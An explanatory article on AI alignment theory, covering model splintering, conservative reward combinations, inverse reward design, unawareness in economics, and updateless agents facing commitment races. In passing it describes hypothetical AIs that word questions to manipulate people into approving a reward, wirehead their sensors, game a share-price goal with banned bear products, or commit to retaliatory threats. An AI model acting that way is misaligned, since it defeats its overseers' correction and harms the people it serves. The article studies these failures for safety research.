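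The reward splinters when the machine meets customers who smile but leave without clicking, or bored customers who click at random. The machine's own growing power can also splinter its reward. A machine that enforces the law can treat the law as fixed during training. If it later becomes able to influence the law, it could "enforce" the law by having it rewritten. The sequel recommends extra caution about such changes. New features can also unify separate rewards. A machine that has to satisfy customers and enforce the law might discover that its programmers approve of both, and treat them as examples of a single aim.

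To measure splintering, the machine lists several reward functions that fit its labelled examples. It gives more weight to functions that are simpler and match the examples more closely. It then calculates how much it would lose by pursuing a weighted mixture of these functions instead of each one separately.

Suppose clicks and smiles have equal weight and the machine can choose between three policies. The first produces 10 clicks and 2 smiles, the second produces 2 clicks and 10 smiles, and the third produces 7 of each. A machine rewarded only for clicks could score 10, and so could one rewarded only for smiles, so the average of the two best scores is 10. The best score on the equal mixture of the two rewards is 7, from the third policy. The gap of 3 measures the splintering. If some policy produced 10 of each, the gap would be 0 and the machine could ignore the ambiguity. When the gap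 exceeds a set threshold, the machine should treat its reward as unclear.

This measure avoids part of the trouble with "approximately equal" because it accounts for what the machine could bring about as well as what it has seen so far. It still depends on the machine having listed the right candidates. Armstrong told AXRP that finding the right extrapolation is one of the bigger challenges, arguably bigger than choosing it from a list. In his view, an agent that hesitates between making videos of happy people and making actual people happy has already solved most of the problem.

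### Asking for help and acting conservatively

Human feedback is slow and expensive, so an agent should ask for it when its reward splinters and choose questions that distinguish between the most plausible candidate rewards. In the rube example, asking whether a furred cube counts would be more useful than asking about another ordinary rube.

Asking people has limits, because a capable agent may be able to predict how the wording of a question will change the answer, even to its opposite. It could then choose its own reward and get people to approve it. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests training the agent on examples of manipulative and honest questions, and having it ask people to judge new ones. Eventually a very capable agent might be able to get any answer it wanted with questions that all pass as honest. The sequel accepts that people can then teach it nothing more, and that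 it has to extrapolate its goals by its own judgement, perhaps with extra caution. This is an uncomfortable result for a safety proposal, since it removes human correction when the agent is most powerful. Armstrong told AXRP that asking people is only a stopgap for current systems.

The agent can also act conservatively by choosing actions that do reasonably well on every plausible version of the reward. One simple method is to maximise the smallest candidate reward. In the rube example, a furred cube raises the count of red objects from 10 to 11 but leaves the count of smooth objects at 10, so the smaller reward does not change. An eleventh ordinary rube raises both to 11. A conservative agent would therefore make ordinary rubes rather than furred cubes.

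Earlier proposals for cautious AI include quantilizers, which choose at random from the best fraction of their available actions instead of always taking the best one. The programmer has to fix that fraction in advance, and Armstrong argues that the method gives no way to choose it. An agent could instead use splintering to decide how cautious to be, pursuing its goal normally while the candidate versions of its goal agree and becoming more careful the more they diverge.

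The method fails if the candidates are exact opposites. When one reward is x and another is −x, the smaller of the two is never above zero, so the best the agent can do is score zero on both. Armstrong accepts this limit and calls conservative combinations a placeholder, not a full method. They are more promising where people's preferences have diminishing returns. For example, few people could say how many human lives the Mona Lisa is worth, but most plausible answers lead to a world that contains both people and art.

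### Unclear instructions and unclear values

Inverse reward design, a method that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, leads to much the same behaviour. It treats the reward that a programmer writes down as evidence about the true reward the programmer had in mind. The agent considers all the true rewards that could have led to the written one and, where they disagree, plans for the worst case. In the rube example, this agent too would consider both a reward for counting red objects and a reward for counting smooth ones, and would avoid making furred cubes.

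Armstrong describes model splintering as almost the same idea as inverse reward design, but with the uncertainty in a different place. In inverse reward design, the agent understands the features but does not know the true reward, whereas in model splintering the reward is clear but refers to features that become unclear in new environments. The distinction matters little to an agent choosing between red and smooth objects. It matters more when the programmer is as unsure as the agent, because there may then be no true reward to discover.

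Stuart Armstrong illustrates this with an AI that runs a company and has learned from examples to raise the company's share price. The AI develops semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and gives prototypes to the shareholders. As the AI planned, the government then bans further production and the company closes, which makes the shares worthless but leaves the shareholders with the only such bears in existence. The bears are good companions and raise their owners' status.

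The AI's task splintered when "raise the share price" and "benefit the shareholders" stopped being equivalent. More feedback could resolve that ambiguity, because people can compare the value of the bears with the value of the lost shares. It is harder to decide whether creating the bears is right at all. Most people have never considered such a question, and their answer may depend on whether they first compare the bears to pets, servants or medical uses of human tissue. An agent that asked them might therefore get a different answer if it described the case differently. Armstrong thinks people still tend to extend their values to such cases without disaster, and that an advanced AI would have to learn to do the same.

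### Why start from imperfect models

In much theoretical work on AI, researchers start with an ideal agent and study how a real one could approximate it. The best-known ideal is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed in the 2000s. It considers every computer program that could be generating its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI needs unlimited computing power, so a practical agent can only approximate it. Armstrong thinks researchers have neglected the step from one imperfect model to the next.

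One of his reasons is that an ideal agent would not notice an ontological crisis. When AIXI sees evidence for quantum mechanics, it lowers the weight of programs that imitate classical physics and raises the weight of programs that imitate quantum physics. It makes the same kind of adjustment after every observation, so it has no sign that a goal defined in classical terms may have lost its meaning and that it should ask for help or be careful.

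A Bayesian could reply that a large enough set of possibilities would have included the missing feature from the beginning. Armstrong accepts that one can always redescribe a change of model this way afterwards, but thinks doing so is misleading. The agent's difficulty was that it lacked the feature, and it doesn't help that Bayesian methods would have worked if the agent had already known about it. One could reply similarly to de Canson's defence of orthodox Bayesianism when an agent has no sensible probability for its catch-all.

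Armstrong also doubts that morality has an ideal to approximate. Nobody has written down a complete moral theory that a machine could follow. People start with rules of thumb and extend them to new cases, and they can often recognise a better extension without knowing what a perfect theory would look like. Even if such a theory existed, it would have to cover every possible universe, while an AI only has to act well in the actual one. A robot that sorts rubes from bleggs needs no theory of odd objects if people remove them first. An ideal can also be too narrow. A list of all possible universes might leave out time travel, for instance, and an agent that relied on the list would have no guidance if time travel turned out to be possible.

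These are good reasons to study the transition, but the ideal is still needed. An agent that only extends its latest model can drift, as the example of the cubes and eggs shows, and Armstrong's solution is for the agent to keep returning to the training environment. Such an agent also needs a standard for deciding which extensions are natural, equivalent to the one an idealised Bayesian agent gets from its prior.

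Armstrong has since been cautious about the formalism. *Generalised models* collects the original proposal and four sequels that recast it in category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the maps between them. His slides list problems with the result, including that features and improvements to Q do not fit into it well. He told AXRP that he had wanted to ensure that any change of ontology, however strange, could be written in one common language. He believed he had succeeded, but did not know whether the formalism was useful for anything except thinking about the problem.

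## Model splintering compared with the economic theory of unawareness

Armstrong developed model splintering separately from the theory of unawareness. His original proposal, its four mathematical sequels and his interview with AXRP never mention Karni and Vierø, Steele and Stefánsson, or Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004). *Interactive Unawareness*, the 2004 paper, has the method of linking richer and poorer descriptions of the world that is closest to his own. It appeared in an economics journal in 2005, fifteen years before Armstrong's proposal. He drew on machine learning and AI alignment instead. The nearest he came to decision theory was to recommend an essay by the alignment researcher Abram Demski on the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms, which define preferences over events without requiring complete descriptions of possible worlds.

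### State spaces linked by projections

Economists had their own reason to use more than one model of the world. In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed that a standard model with a single set of states cannot represent partial unawareness. Given a few basic assumptions, an agent in such a model who is unaware of anything is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

Heifetz and colleagues avoid this result by using a separate state space for each vocabulary. Suppose an object can be red or not, smooth or not, and a cube or not. The richest space describes all three properties and has eight states. Poorer spaces describe two, one or none of them. A projection maps each state in a richer space to a state in a poorer one by dropping some of the properties, and dropping shape and then texture gives the same result as dropping both at once.

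The spaces contain 27 states in total. The object is a cube in nine of them and not a cube in another nine. The remaining nine belong to spaces that do not describe shape, so neither "it is a cube" nor "it is not a cube" holds there. Someone who considers only states from those spaces is unaware of the question, so she does not know whether the object is a cube and does not know that she does not know.

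Armstrong's map q also discards information. For example, it drops the volume of the molecules from the newer model of a gas. Karni and Vierø use the same kind of projection when an agent discovers a new act, and they note its resemblance to the work of Heifetz, Meier and Schipper.

The constructions differ in which states a projection has to cover. In *Interactive Unawareness*, it must map every state in the richer space to a state in the poorer one. If the filmgoer has thought only of thrillers and comedies, a drama must project to a state in which the film is neither, which works much like a catch-all. Heifetz and colleagues also assume that an agent never rules out the true state as described in her own vocabulary, so their agents can have an incomplete picture of the world but not a false one. A filmgoer who is certain that the film is a thriller or a comedy violates this assumption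 if it is a drama.

Armstrong's q maps new environments to old ones but may leave some new environments without an old counterpart, so it can represent both kinds of awareness growth. The change is a refinement when q maps several new environments to one old environment, and an expansion when some new environments are outside q's domain. The table applies this to an agent from Karni and Vierø's theory who starts with two acts and two consequences, and therefore four states.

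| Discovery | States afterwards | With an old counterpart | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third consequence | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| A third act | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Both | 27 | 12 | 15 |

Karni and Vierø prove separate theorems for new consequences, new acts, and events that the agent could describe but thought impossible. Their example of the third case is the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, when doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water, a link the doctors believed did not exist. In Armstrong's notation, learning about such a link changes Q but not the features or environments.

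### Reverse Bayesianism as a special case

Armstrong's notation makes it possible to say exactly how his requirement relates to reverse Bayesianism. Q*₀ stands for the new model's predictions translated into the old model's terms. Suppose these match the old predictions exactly, so that Q*₀ = Q, and let a and b be two old environments with positive probability. If the agent learns that the environment is one of these two, the old and new models must give a the same probability:

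Q*(q⁻¹(a)) / [Q*(q⁻¹(a)) + Q*(q⁻¹(b))] = Q(a) / [Q(a) + Q(b)].

The corresponding equation holds for b. Dividing one by the other gives

Q*(q⁻¹(a)) / Q*(q⁻¹(b)) = Q(a) / Q(b),

which is reverse Bayesianism. For a new act, q⁻¹(a) is the set of finer states that replace a. For a new consequence, it is simply a itself.

The derivation also works in the other direction if every old environment had positive probability. When the ratios between the old probabilities stay the same, the discovery multiplies each of those probabilities by the same number, which cancels out of any prediction about the old environments. This number is 0.8 when the filmgoer thinks of dramas and 1 when she only divides films into easy and hard ones.

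Reverse Bayesianism for old events is therefore the case in which the new model agrees perfectly with the old one about everything the old one covered. Armstrong's condition is weaker, since Q*₀ only has to be at least as good as Q. The filmgoer who raises her probability for a thriller from 0.6 to 0.72 after thinking about the cinema's owner violates Karni and Vierø's rule, but she may satisfy Armstrong's. If the cinema shows thrillers on 75 per cent of evenings, 0.72 is more accurate and her new model can count as a model refinement, but if it shows them on 55 per cent, her old figure was better.

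The filmgoer cannot yet tell which of these frequencies is the true one, so Armstrong's condition does not help her choose a new probability. The condition classifies a change of model once someone can compare the results. Reverse Bayesianism gives her a rule she can apply at the moment of discovery, although the rule is sometimes wrong.

### Fixed values and open values

The larger difference concerns values. Karni and Vierø hold the agent's ranking of familiar lotteries fixed and study how her beliefs change. Steele and Stefánsson also take an agent's ends as given and leave the analysis of those ends to others. Armstrong treats how to extend the goal as the problem to solve.

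Suppose a young man in an honour culture values honour at 1, wealth at 0.6 and having neither at 0. He believes the army would bring him honour with probability 0.7 and trade would certainly make him rich, so he prefers the army. He then realises that a soldier can gain a reputation without integrity, a combination he had never considered, and he gives it probability 0.5. Following reverse Bayesianism, he halves his other probabilities for the army, to 0.35 for honour and 0.15 for nothing. If reputation alone is as good as honour, the army is now worth 0.85 to him. If reputation without integrity is worth nothing, the army is worth 0.35, and he should go into trade.

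His beliefs follow the rule fully, but they don't determine what he should do. Karni and Vierø's agent would not have this problem, because their axioms require her to have complete preferences at every level of awareness. As soon as she discovers a new consequence, she can rank it against all the others, and its utility can be inferred from her choices. Armstrong wants to know where that ranking should come from, especially for a machine whose designers never considered the case.

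The two approaches are closer in how they treat cases the old model already covered. Karni and Vierø's axioms preserve the value of every old consequence, and an exact refactoring preserves the reward of every environment with an old counterpart. Two exact refactorings can therefore conflict only outside the domain of q, so the conflict comes from expansion. In the honour example, it comes from lives with reputation but no integrity, or integrity but no reputation, which the old model left out.

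A pure refinement can still splinter a goal in another way. The old reward translates exactly into the new features, but the translation may be too complicated to count as natural. Something like this happened to the Greek concept of fire.

Armstrong also wants changes in values to make sense in retrospect. He told AXRP that an agent should extend its goals in a way compatible with a Bayesian agent gaining information, even though it did not start with the necessary prior. He contrasted this with methods, including some of his own, that replace one utility function with another. Reverse Bayesianism sets a similar standard for beliefs, because an agent who becomes aware of a new possibility and later rules it out gets her old probabilities back.

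### What each theory could supply to the other

Armstrong's agent could use reverse Bayesianism as a default. If a discovery gives it no reason to revise its old predictions, it can keep the ratios between their probabilities and concentrate on how the discovery affects its goal. It would then need a justification to change those ratios, such as better accuracy on past data.

The work of Heifetz and colleagues would be useful when a person and a machine notice different things. In their main example, the owner of a firm knows the firm might face a lawsuit but has not thought of an innovation that could raise its value. A potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. Both may be willing to trade, although in standard models rational agents with common knowledge of their rationality never trade on differences in information alone. The model can also describe what one person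 believes about another's awareness.

Armstrong considers a similar pair, two agents that sort rubes from bleggs using different features. Suppose one uses colour and texture and the other uses shape and glow. They agree about every object in training, so their answers don't reveal the difference. A machine that understood this could work out which distinctions its supervisor had never considered. It would also have to allow for its questions changing what the supervisor is aware of. Asking about furred cubes makes the supervisor aware of them, so the supervisor answers with a richer state space than they had when they set the task. Karni and Vierø's theory models this change, but *Interactive Unawareness* does not, because awareness in it does not grow over time.

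Economists could in turn use Armstrong's approach to relax the assumption that an agent immediately knows the value of every new consequence. The young man could keep both valuations of reputation and choose cautiously, judging each career by its lowest value. That value is 0.35 for the army and 0.6 for trade, so he would choose trade. An economic theory of such agents would have to give up the assumption of complete preferences, or at least explain how a cautious rule produces them.

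Armstrong's experiments also bear on which distinctions an agent should draw, a question that Karni and Vierø leave outside their theory. He described to AXRP a task in which each image shows one handwritten digit above another. Images of two zeros have the label "zero" and images of two ones have the label "one". People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but each curve in each digit would also work as a feature. Unlabelled images can narrow the choice of features. If many of them show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between the upper and lower digits, but a different distinction matters if they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another.

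### Holtman's objection

Koen Holtman objected that Armstrong had merged two different problems. Suppose someone trains a program to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black cats and white dogs. The program learns to go by colour, so it calls a white cat a dog. It has entered a new distribution, where its inputs no longer resemble its training data, but its features and probabilities have not changed. Holtman would reserve the term "model splintering" for something a learning system does to itself. He added that in many systems, from AIXI to most deep neural networks, the set of features never changes.

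Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since lessons from one situation might apply to the other. Holtman answered that it matters for prevention. One might keep a system from entering a new distribution by improving its surroundings or helping it detect unfamiliar inputs, but keeping it from changing its own model dangerously requires altering how it learns. He agreed that once something had gone wrong, the remedies might be much the same, such as switching the system off. Armstrong replied that he was most interested in what an agent could do for itself without being switched off. Two years later he still placed both situations on one continuum.

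The theory of unawareness supports Holtman's classification. The program can represent every possible picture of the size it accepts, including all the white cats, so a white cat adds nothing to its state space. Armstrong's formalism can describe the case as an expansion, but only if someone restricts the old model's environments to pictures like those in training, which the program itself does not do. Armstrong's reply is stronger on treatment, because going back to the training pictures and noticing that colour and species always went together would help in both situations.

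Holtman proposes preventing splintering by defining the reward using only features that every later model will keep, such as readings from the agent's sensors and commands to its motors. This keeps the goal well defined but makes it depend on readings instead of the things they measure. Unless the designers protect the sensors, the agent may therefore engage in the wireheading that Armstrong hoped to detect.

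### Generalised models as a category

In mathematics, a category consists of objects and arrows between them, called morphisms, that can be combined one after another. In *Generalised models as a category*, the objects are Armstrong's models. Each morphism is a relation r that links environments in one model to environments in another. For any sets of environments E₀ in the old model and E₁ in the new one, it must satisfy

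Q₀(E₀) ≤ Q₁(r(E₀)) and Q₁(E₁) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(E₁)).

Here r(E₀) contains everything linked to E₀. One can picture probability flowing along the links, with none lost or added. Armstrong proves that if two models satisfy this condition, there is an underlying model that has the features of both and from which each can be recovered.

A sequel gives Armstrong's version of reverse Bayesianism, though not under that name. A refinement satisfies the condition on morphisms if the probabilities of the finer worlds add up to the probability of the old world they replace, which is Karni and Vierø's rule for a new act. Armstrong describes a Bayesian update as removing some worlds without rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1. The reverse, an expansion, adds worlds and leaves the old weights unchanged, as Karni and Vierø require for a new consequence. But it fails the condition on morphisms, because the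 new worlds have weight that did not come from any old world.

To compare models that disagree, Armstrong defines a length L(r), the smallest total change to the two sets of probabilities that would make r satisfy the condition. When the filmgoer divides films into easy and hard ones and raises her probability for a thriller from 0.6 to 0.72, the length is 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24. If she had kept the old ratio, it would have been 0. L therefore measures how far an agent departs from reverse Bayesianism in refinements, but not in expansions, where it can be positive even if she follows the rule exactly. For example, if she follows it and gives dramas a probability of 0.2, the length is 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.4.

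Armstrong (2021), in *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, proposes L as a measure of how severe an ontological crisis is. He also extends the theorem about underlying models to cases where the two models disagree, using a number α between 0 and 1 to divide the error between them. At α = 1, the new model is right and all the error is in the old one. At α = 0.5, the filmgoer's underlying probability for a thriller would be 0.66, halfway between her old and new figures.

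L depends on how much the two models' predictions differ and how likely the unusual situations are, but not on the agent's goal or how differently the models describe the world. A new model that gives furred cubes a probability of one in a million may be very close to the old one by this measure, even though an agent that counts red objects could fill the room with furred cubes.

Armstrong suggests measuring the difference in description by how much a model's features reveal about one another. In a small model of a gas, where pressure and volume each take values from 1 to 4 and temperature is their product, this measure comes to about 3.08 bits. Adding a second copy of temperature under another name raises it to about 6.16 bits, although the copy adds no information about gases. The measure therefore depends heavily on how someone lists the features.

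In his slides, Armstrong describes most changes of model as refinements followed by improvements. A refinement divides the old environments without changing the total probability of each, and an improvement then replaces the resulting probabilities with better ones. This resembles the two-stage defence of reverse Bayesianism, but Armstrong does not have to explain what prompts the second step, because he is comparing two models rather than describing how an agent moves from one to the other. He counts changes of environment among the parts that work, but lists improvements and the handling of features as unfinished. He says that both gaps make it hard to understand changes of model, which he had wanted the formalism to clarify.

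*Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, a 2022 critique by a category theorist, finds a more basic problem in the choice of morphisms. A relation specifies only whether two worlds are compatible, but the models use probabilities. Suppose two old worlds and two new ones each have probability 1/2, and every old world is linked to every new one. All the probability might flow along two of the links, or a quarter along each of the four. The relation does not determine which, so the underlying model is not unique. The paper proposes replacing the relation with a joint probability distribution over the features of both models. This would settle how the probability flows, but any two complete probability distributions have a joint distribution that treats them as independent, so the existence of a morphism would no longer show that two models were compatible.

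The sequels also drop the set of environments E from the definition of a model, because Q can be zero outside it. This is mathematically convenient, but it erases the distinction between situations the model was never meant to cover and situations it treats as impossible, which theorists of unawareness try to preserve. The 2022 critique also objects to other restrictions, such as conditions that work only when each world has its own probability, and concludes that nobody has yet identified the right class of morphisms. Its author hopes that a suitable class would let researchers prove when a method of updating a model is safe and when it must fail.

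## Commitments made before an agent knows all the possibilities

Armstrong's agent can return to its training examples whenever a discovery makes its goal unclear, but an agent that has committed to a plan has less freedom. It may have had good reason to commit before it had thought of everything that mattered, and then discover a possibility that would have led it to choose a different plan. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) studied this problem for the Center on Long-Term Risk in *Open-minded updatelessness*. They worried that an early artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, might make a catastrophic commitment because it had failed to think of something.

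### Updateless agents

Updateless decision theory began with Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. One of Dai's examples is counterfactual mugging, in which Omega, an imaginary being that is very good at predicting choices, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks an AI for 100 dollars. If the coin lands tails, Omega gives the AI 10,000 dollars, but only if Omega predicts that the AI would have paid after heads.

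Before the toss, a plan to pay looks better than a plan to refuse. If Omega predicts correctly, an AI that plans to pay ends up with nothing after heads and 10,100 dollars after tails, an average of 5,050. If it plans to refuse, it has 100 dollars either way. But once the coin has landed heads, paying just costs the AI 100 dollars. An agent that conditionalises on heads will therefore refuse, even though it would have committed to paying before the toss.

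An updateless agent pays. It compares policies, each of which specifies an action for every observation the agent might make, and follows the one with the highest expected utility according to its starting beliefs, whatever it later observes. Omega's predictions need not be perfect. If the AI values only money, paying is the better policy as long as it raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

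Updateless agents can still respond to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an AI estimates the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn will be red. The urn starts with five red balls and five white ones. The best policy is to report the proportion of red balls remaining, which is 5/10 at first and 4/9 after a red ball is drawn. A Bayesian who conditionalises would report the same numbers. The two kinds of agent act differently mainly when the outcome in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another, for example when somebody predicts the agent's behaviour.

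Dai's original version of the theory evaluated each action separately, which can leave an agent with less than it could have had. Suppose an agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between 10 and 20 dollars, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently after the other result. It may choose 10 dollars after either result because it expects that it would have chosen 10 after the other. LessWrong's wiki entry on the theory describes a correction in which the agent chooses its whole policy at once, and so takes 20 dollars after either result.

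The wiki entry applies the same reasoning to threats. Suppose a woman threatens to hunt down anyone who steals from her. After a small theft, carrying out the threat would leave her worse off than letting the thief go, so standard game theory treats the threat as empty. An updateless agent would still carry it out if thieves who knew she would do so rarely stole from her, because she would then rarely have to hunt anyone down.

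### Commitment races

In a game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver can then only swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that agents who choose purely by expected consequences have a general incentive to commit first, because such agents give in to commitments they already know about. An agent may learn of a commitment by predicting it, so who learns about whom matters more than who commits earlier in time.

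Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so Kokotajlo expects such agents to want to do it as early as possible. They would all benefit if each learned more before committing, but each does better by committing first.

In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. The first AI objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The second objects to any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose they are dividing a resource, and the first AI's gain equals its share while the second AI's gain is the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives the first AI about 67 per cent of the resource, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it about 62 per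 cent. If each AI has committed to its own standard, they could go to war over the 5 per cent difference.

Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races are a big problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) is more optimistic about artificial superintelligence (ASI) solving them. It starts with a civilisation that locks itself into retaliating against threats before it learns what any particular AI would threaten. An AI that understands this has nothing to gain from threatening it. According to the post, this commitment alone is not a complete solution. The two bargaining AIs illustrate one difficulty, since both had locked themselves into a similar policy and differed only about what it covered.

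Macé and colleagues add that an agent in a hurry has less time to think of what might matter. For example, an AGI might commit to a bargaining position without having conceived of the other side's view of fairness.

### Chicken against a predictor

Macé and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of Chicken in which Alice plays against a predictor. The predictor dares or swerves first, and Alice sees its move before choosing her own. Her payoff is 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. If both swerve, her payoff is between −1 and 0.

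A normal predictor foresees perfectly what Alice would do and responds in its own interest, so it dares only if she would swerve in reply. Suppose Alice decides only after seeing the predictor's move. If it dares, she gets −1 by swerving and −10 by daring, so she swerves. The predictor foresees this and dares, so she gets −1. An updateless Alice can instead adopt the policy of daring whatever the predictor does. The predictor foresees this and swerves, so she gets 0.

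A crazy predictor dares no matter what Alice's policy is. It might dare by mistake, because it wrongly expects her to swerve, or because it evolved to like crashing. Macé and colleagues concede that such a predictor may be quite unlikely in Chicken, but they think the same structure is more plausible in bargaining, where the other side may have committed to a principle of fairness.

Let p(C) be the probability that Alice assigns to the crazy type before the game. If she always dares, she gets 0 from a normal predictor and −10 from a crazy one. If she plans to swerve when the predictor dares, both types will dare and she gets −1 from either. The expected utilities are

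U(always dare) = (1 − p(C)) × 0 + p(C) × (−10) = −10p(C)

U(swerve when the predictor dares) = −1.

Alice should therefore plan to swerve if p(C) is above 1/10.

| p(C) | Always dare | Swerve when the predictor dares | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.2 | −1 | Always dare |
| 0.1 | −1 | −1 | Equally good |
| 0.3 | −3 | −1 | Swerve |

If a crash is K times as bad as giving way, Alice should plan to swerve when the probability of the crazy type is above 1/K. For a crash that is a thousand times as bad, that threshold is one in a thousand. Whether an agent has overlooked a remote possibility therefore matters more when a failed commitment would be more disastrous.

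Commitment can turn out badly even if Alice has thought of everything. Suppose p(C) is 0.02, so she adopts the policy of always daring, and the predictor then dares. A normal predictor would never dare against this policy, so Alice can work out that this one is crazy. She dares anyway and gets −10. By her starting beliefs, the policy was worth the risk of this crash, because its expected utility was −0.2, compared with −1 for the alternative.

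### A predictor Alice has not thought of

Now suppose the crazy type has never occurred to Alice. She assumes the predictor is normal, so always daring seems to give her 0 without risk. She commits to it, and the predictor dares too.

Macé and colleagues assume that this surprise makes her think of the crazy type. They note that she might have thought of another possibility instead, such as that the predictor did swerve and her senses deceived her.

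Alice's actions can now depend on what she is aware of as well as on what she has seen, so Macé and colleagues distinguish three histories, or situations in which she might have to choose.

| History | Predictor's move | Types Alice has thought of | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | Swerves | Normal | A normal predictor foresees that she would dare at h3 |
| h2 | Dares | Normal | Only in Alice's initial picture of the game |
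| h3 | Dares | Normal and crazy | The predictor is crazy, or is normal and foresees that she would swerve at h3 |

The list includes history h2 because Alice cannot plan for h3 in advance. Before the game, she can consider what she would do if the predictor dared, but she imagines making that choice with only normal predictors in mind, and she decides she would dare. When a predictor actually dares, she thinks of the crazy type and is at h3, which her original plan did not cover.

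Each of her possible policies is a string of three letters, one for each history, with d for daring and s for swerving. Her initial plan settles the first two letters as dd, so at h3 she has to choose between ddd and dds. Macé and colleagues write p_h3(C) for the prior probability she assigns to the crazy type at h3. Under that prior, ddd is worth −10p_h3(C) and dds is worth −1.

### Closed-minded and open-minded agents

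A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its existing plan even when its awareness grows. At h3, a closed-minded Alice acts as if she had never thought of the crazy type, so she dares. She is consistent over time, but she will crash into a crazy predictor even if she now believes that such predictors are common. Closed-mindedness may also give no guidance, as when a player who has planned a move in a board game discovers a rule that forbids it. Macé and colleagues do not consider this a serious problem, because the player could switch to the most similar plan that the rules allow.

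When an open-minded updateless agent becomes aware of new possibilities, it revises its prior and judges its plan again. It judges policies from the point of view it had when it became updateless, which Macé and colleagues call time 0 and which for Alice is the start of the game. An agent has open-minded priors if, whenever its awareness grows, it adopts the probabilities it now thinks it should have assigned at time 0 to everything it is now aware of.

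Alice asks how probable she should have considered crazy predictors before the game if she had thought of them. This differs from conditionalisation because she does not count the predictor's daring as evidence that it is crazy.

The term "open-minded" comes from *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015), whose agents treat such evidence differently. In its example, a food inspector tests five dishes for salmonella. She thinks each dish has a 1 per cent chance of being infected if the kitchen is careful about precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it is careless. All five tests are positive, and it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated. Suppose she thinks contaminated strips should have had a prior of 0.01, with the rest divided equally between a careful and a careless kitchen. Five positive results have a probability of 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 if the kitchen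 is careless, almost zero if it is careful, and 1 if the strips are contaminated. Conditionalising on the results raises the probability that the strips are contaminated from 0.01 to about 0.98.

Wenmackers and Romeijn want old evidence to support a new hypothesis in this way. An agent with open-minded priors in Macé and colleagues' sense would stop at 0.01 and judge its policies by that number. The inspector would probably make the same decision by either method, because nobody is predicting her decision, but Alice's decision may depend on the method, because a normal predictor responds to her policy.

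Macé and colleagues call their preferred rule ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness, where "ex ante" means judged in advance. An agent satisfies the rule up to a given history if, each time its awareness grew in that history, it had open-minded priors and began to follow the best available policy as judged from time 0. A policy is available only if it matches what the agent has already done. For instance, if Alice had thrown out her steering wheel before thinking of the crazy type, she could no longer choose a policy of keeping it.

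Under this rule, Alice should follow dds if p_h3(C) is above 1/10. Otherwise she should follow ddd, as a closed-minded agent would. An open-minded Alice can therefore still crash. If she decides that crazy predictors should have had a prior of 0.05, she will dare against one, even though her policy would have deterred any normal predictor.

The case for the rule is that Alice follows the policy she should have chosen at the outset, judged by what she knows now. If she had thought of crazy predictors before the game and given them a probability of 0.3, then under an updateless theory she should have planned to swerve. It is hard to see why she should be bound to a policy worth −3 instead of −1 because she thought of them a little later. The rule does make her exploitable, because a normal predictor may dare in order to make her think of the crazy type. The alignment researcher Abram Demski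 has since proposed other versions, which are listed on LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* page.

### Games with more than one tree

Macé and colleagues state their rule informally but say that generalized extensive-form games would allow a fully rigorous definition. They use these games to represent Alice's situation. The framework comes from *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2009), a working paper that became a journal article in 2013. Schipper also commented on Macé and colleagues' work.

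An ordinary extensive-form game is a tree. The branches represent moves by the players or by chance, and each path ends in payoffs. When a player can't tell which of several points she has reached, those points form an information set. In the standard theory, every player knows the whole tree.

A generalized game has several trees. The largest contains everything that can really happen, while a smaller one leaves out some branches and represents what a player has in mind at some point. A player whose true position is in the large tree can have an information set in a smaller tree. In Alice's game, the large tree contains both types of predictor, and the small one contains only the normal type. If a normal predictor swerves, Alice's information set is h1, in the small tree. If a predictor of either type dares, her information set is h3, in the large tree. One of the conditions that Heifetz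 and colleagues impose is that when a player thinks about her own future views of the game, those views must stay within the tree she currently has in mind. History h2, in the small tree, follows from this condition.

Using one tree in which Alice assigns probability zero to the crazy type is not equivalent to modelling her as unaware of it. Heifetz and colleagues explain why with an example. A woman has to choose between two policies after hearing from an expert who shares her interests and faces a heavy penalty for lying. She believes circumstances favour the first policy, but the expert recommends the second. If she had thought of circumstances that favour the second and given them probability zero, she can make sense of the advice only by concluding that they hold after all, so she follows it. If she has never conceived of them, she can only conclude that the expert is behaving irrationally,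 and she keeps to the first policy. The surprise could also lead her to imagine something false, such as that the expert's interests now conflict with hers, and she would again ignore the advice.

The difference matters at least as much for an updateless agent. If Alice had considered the crazy type and assigned it a prior of zero, always daring would be worth −10 × 0 = 0 to her, and seeing a predictor dare would not change this. If she had never considered the crazy type, she would have no earlier prior to keep and would have to choose one.

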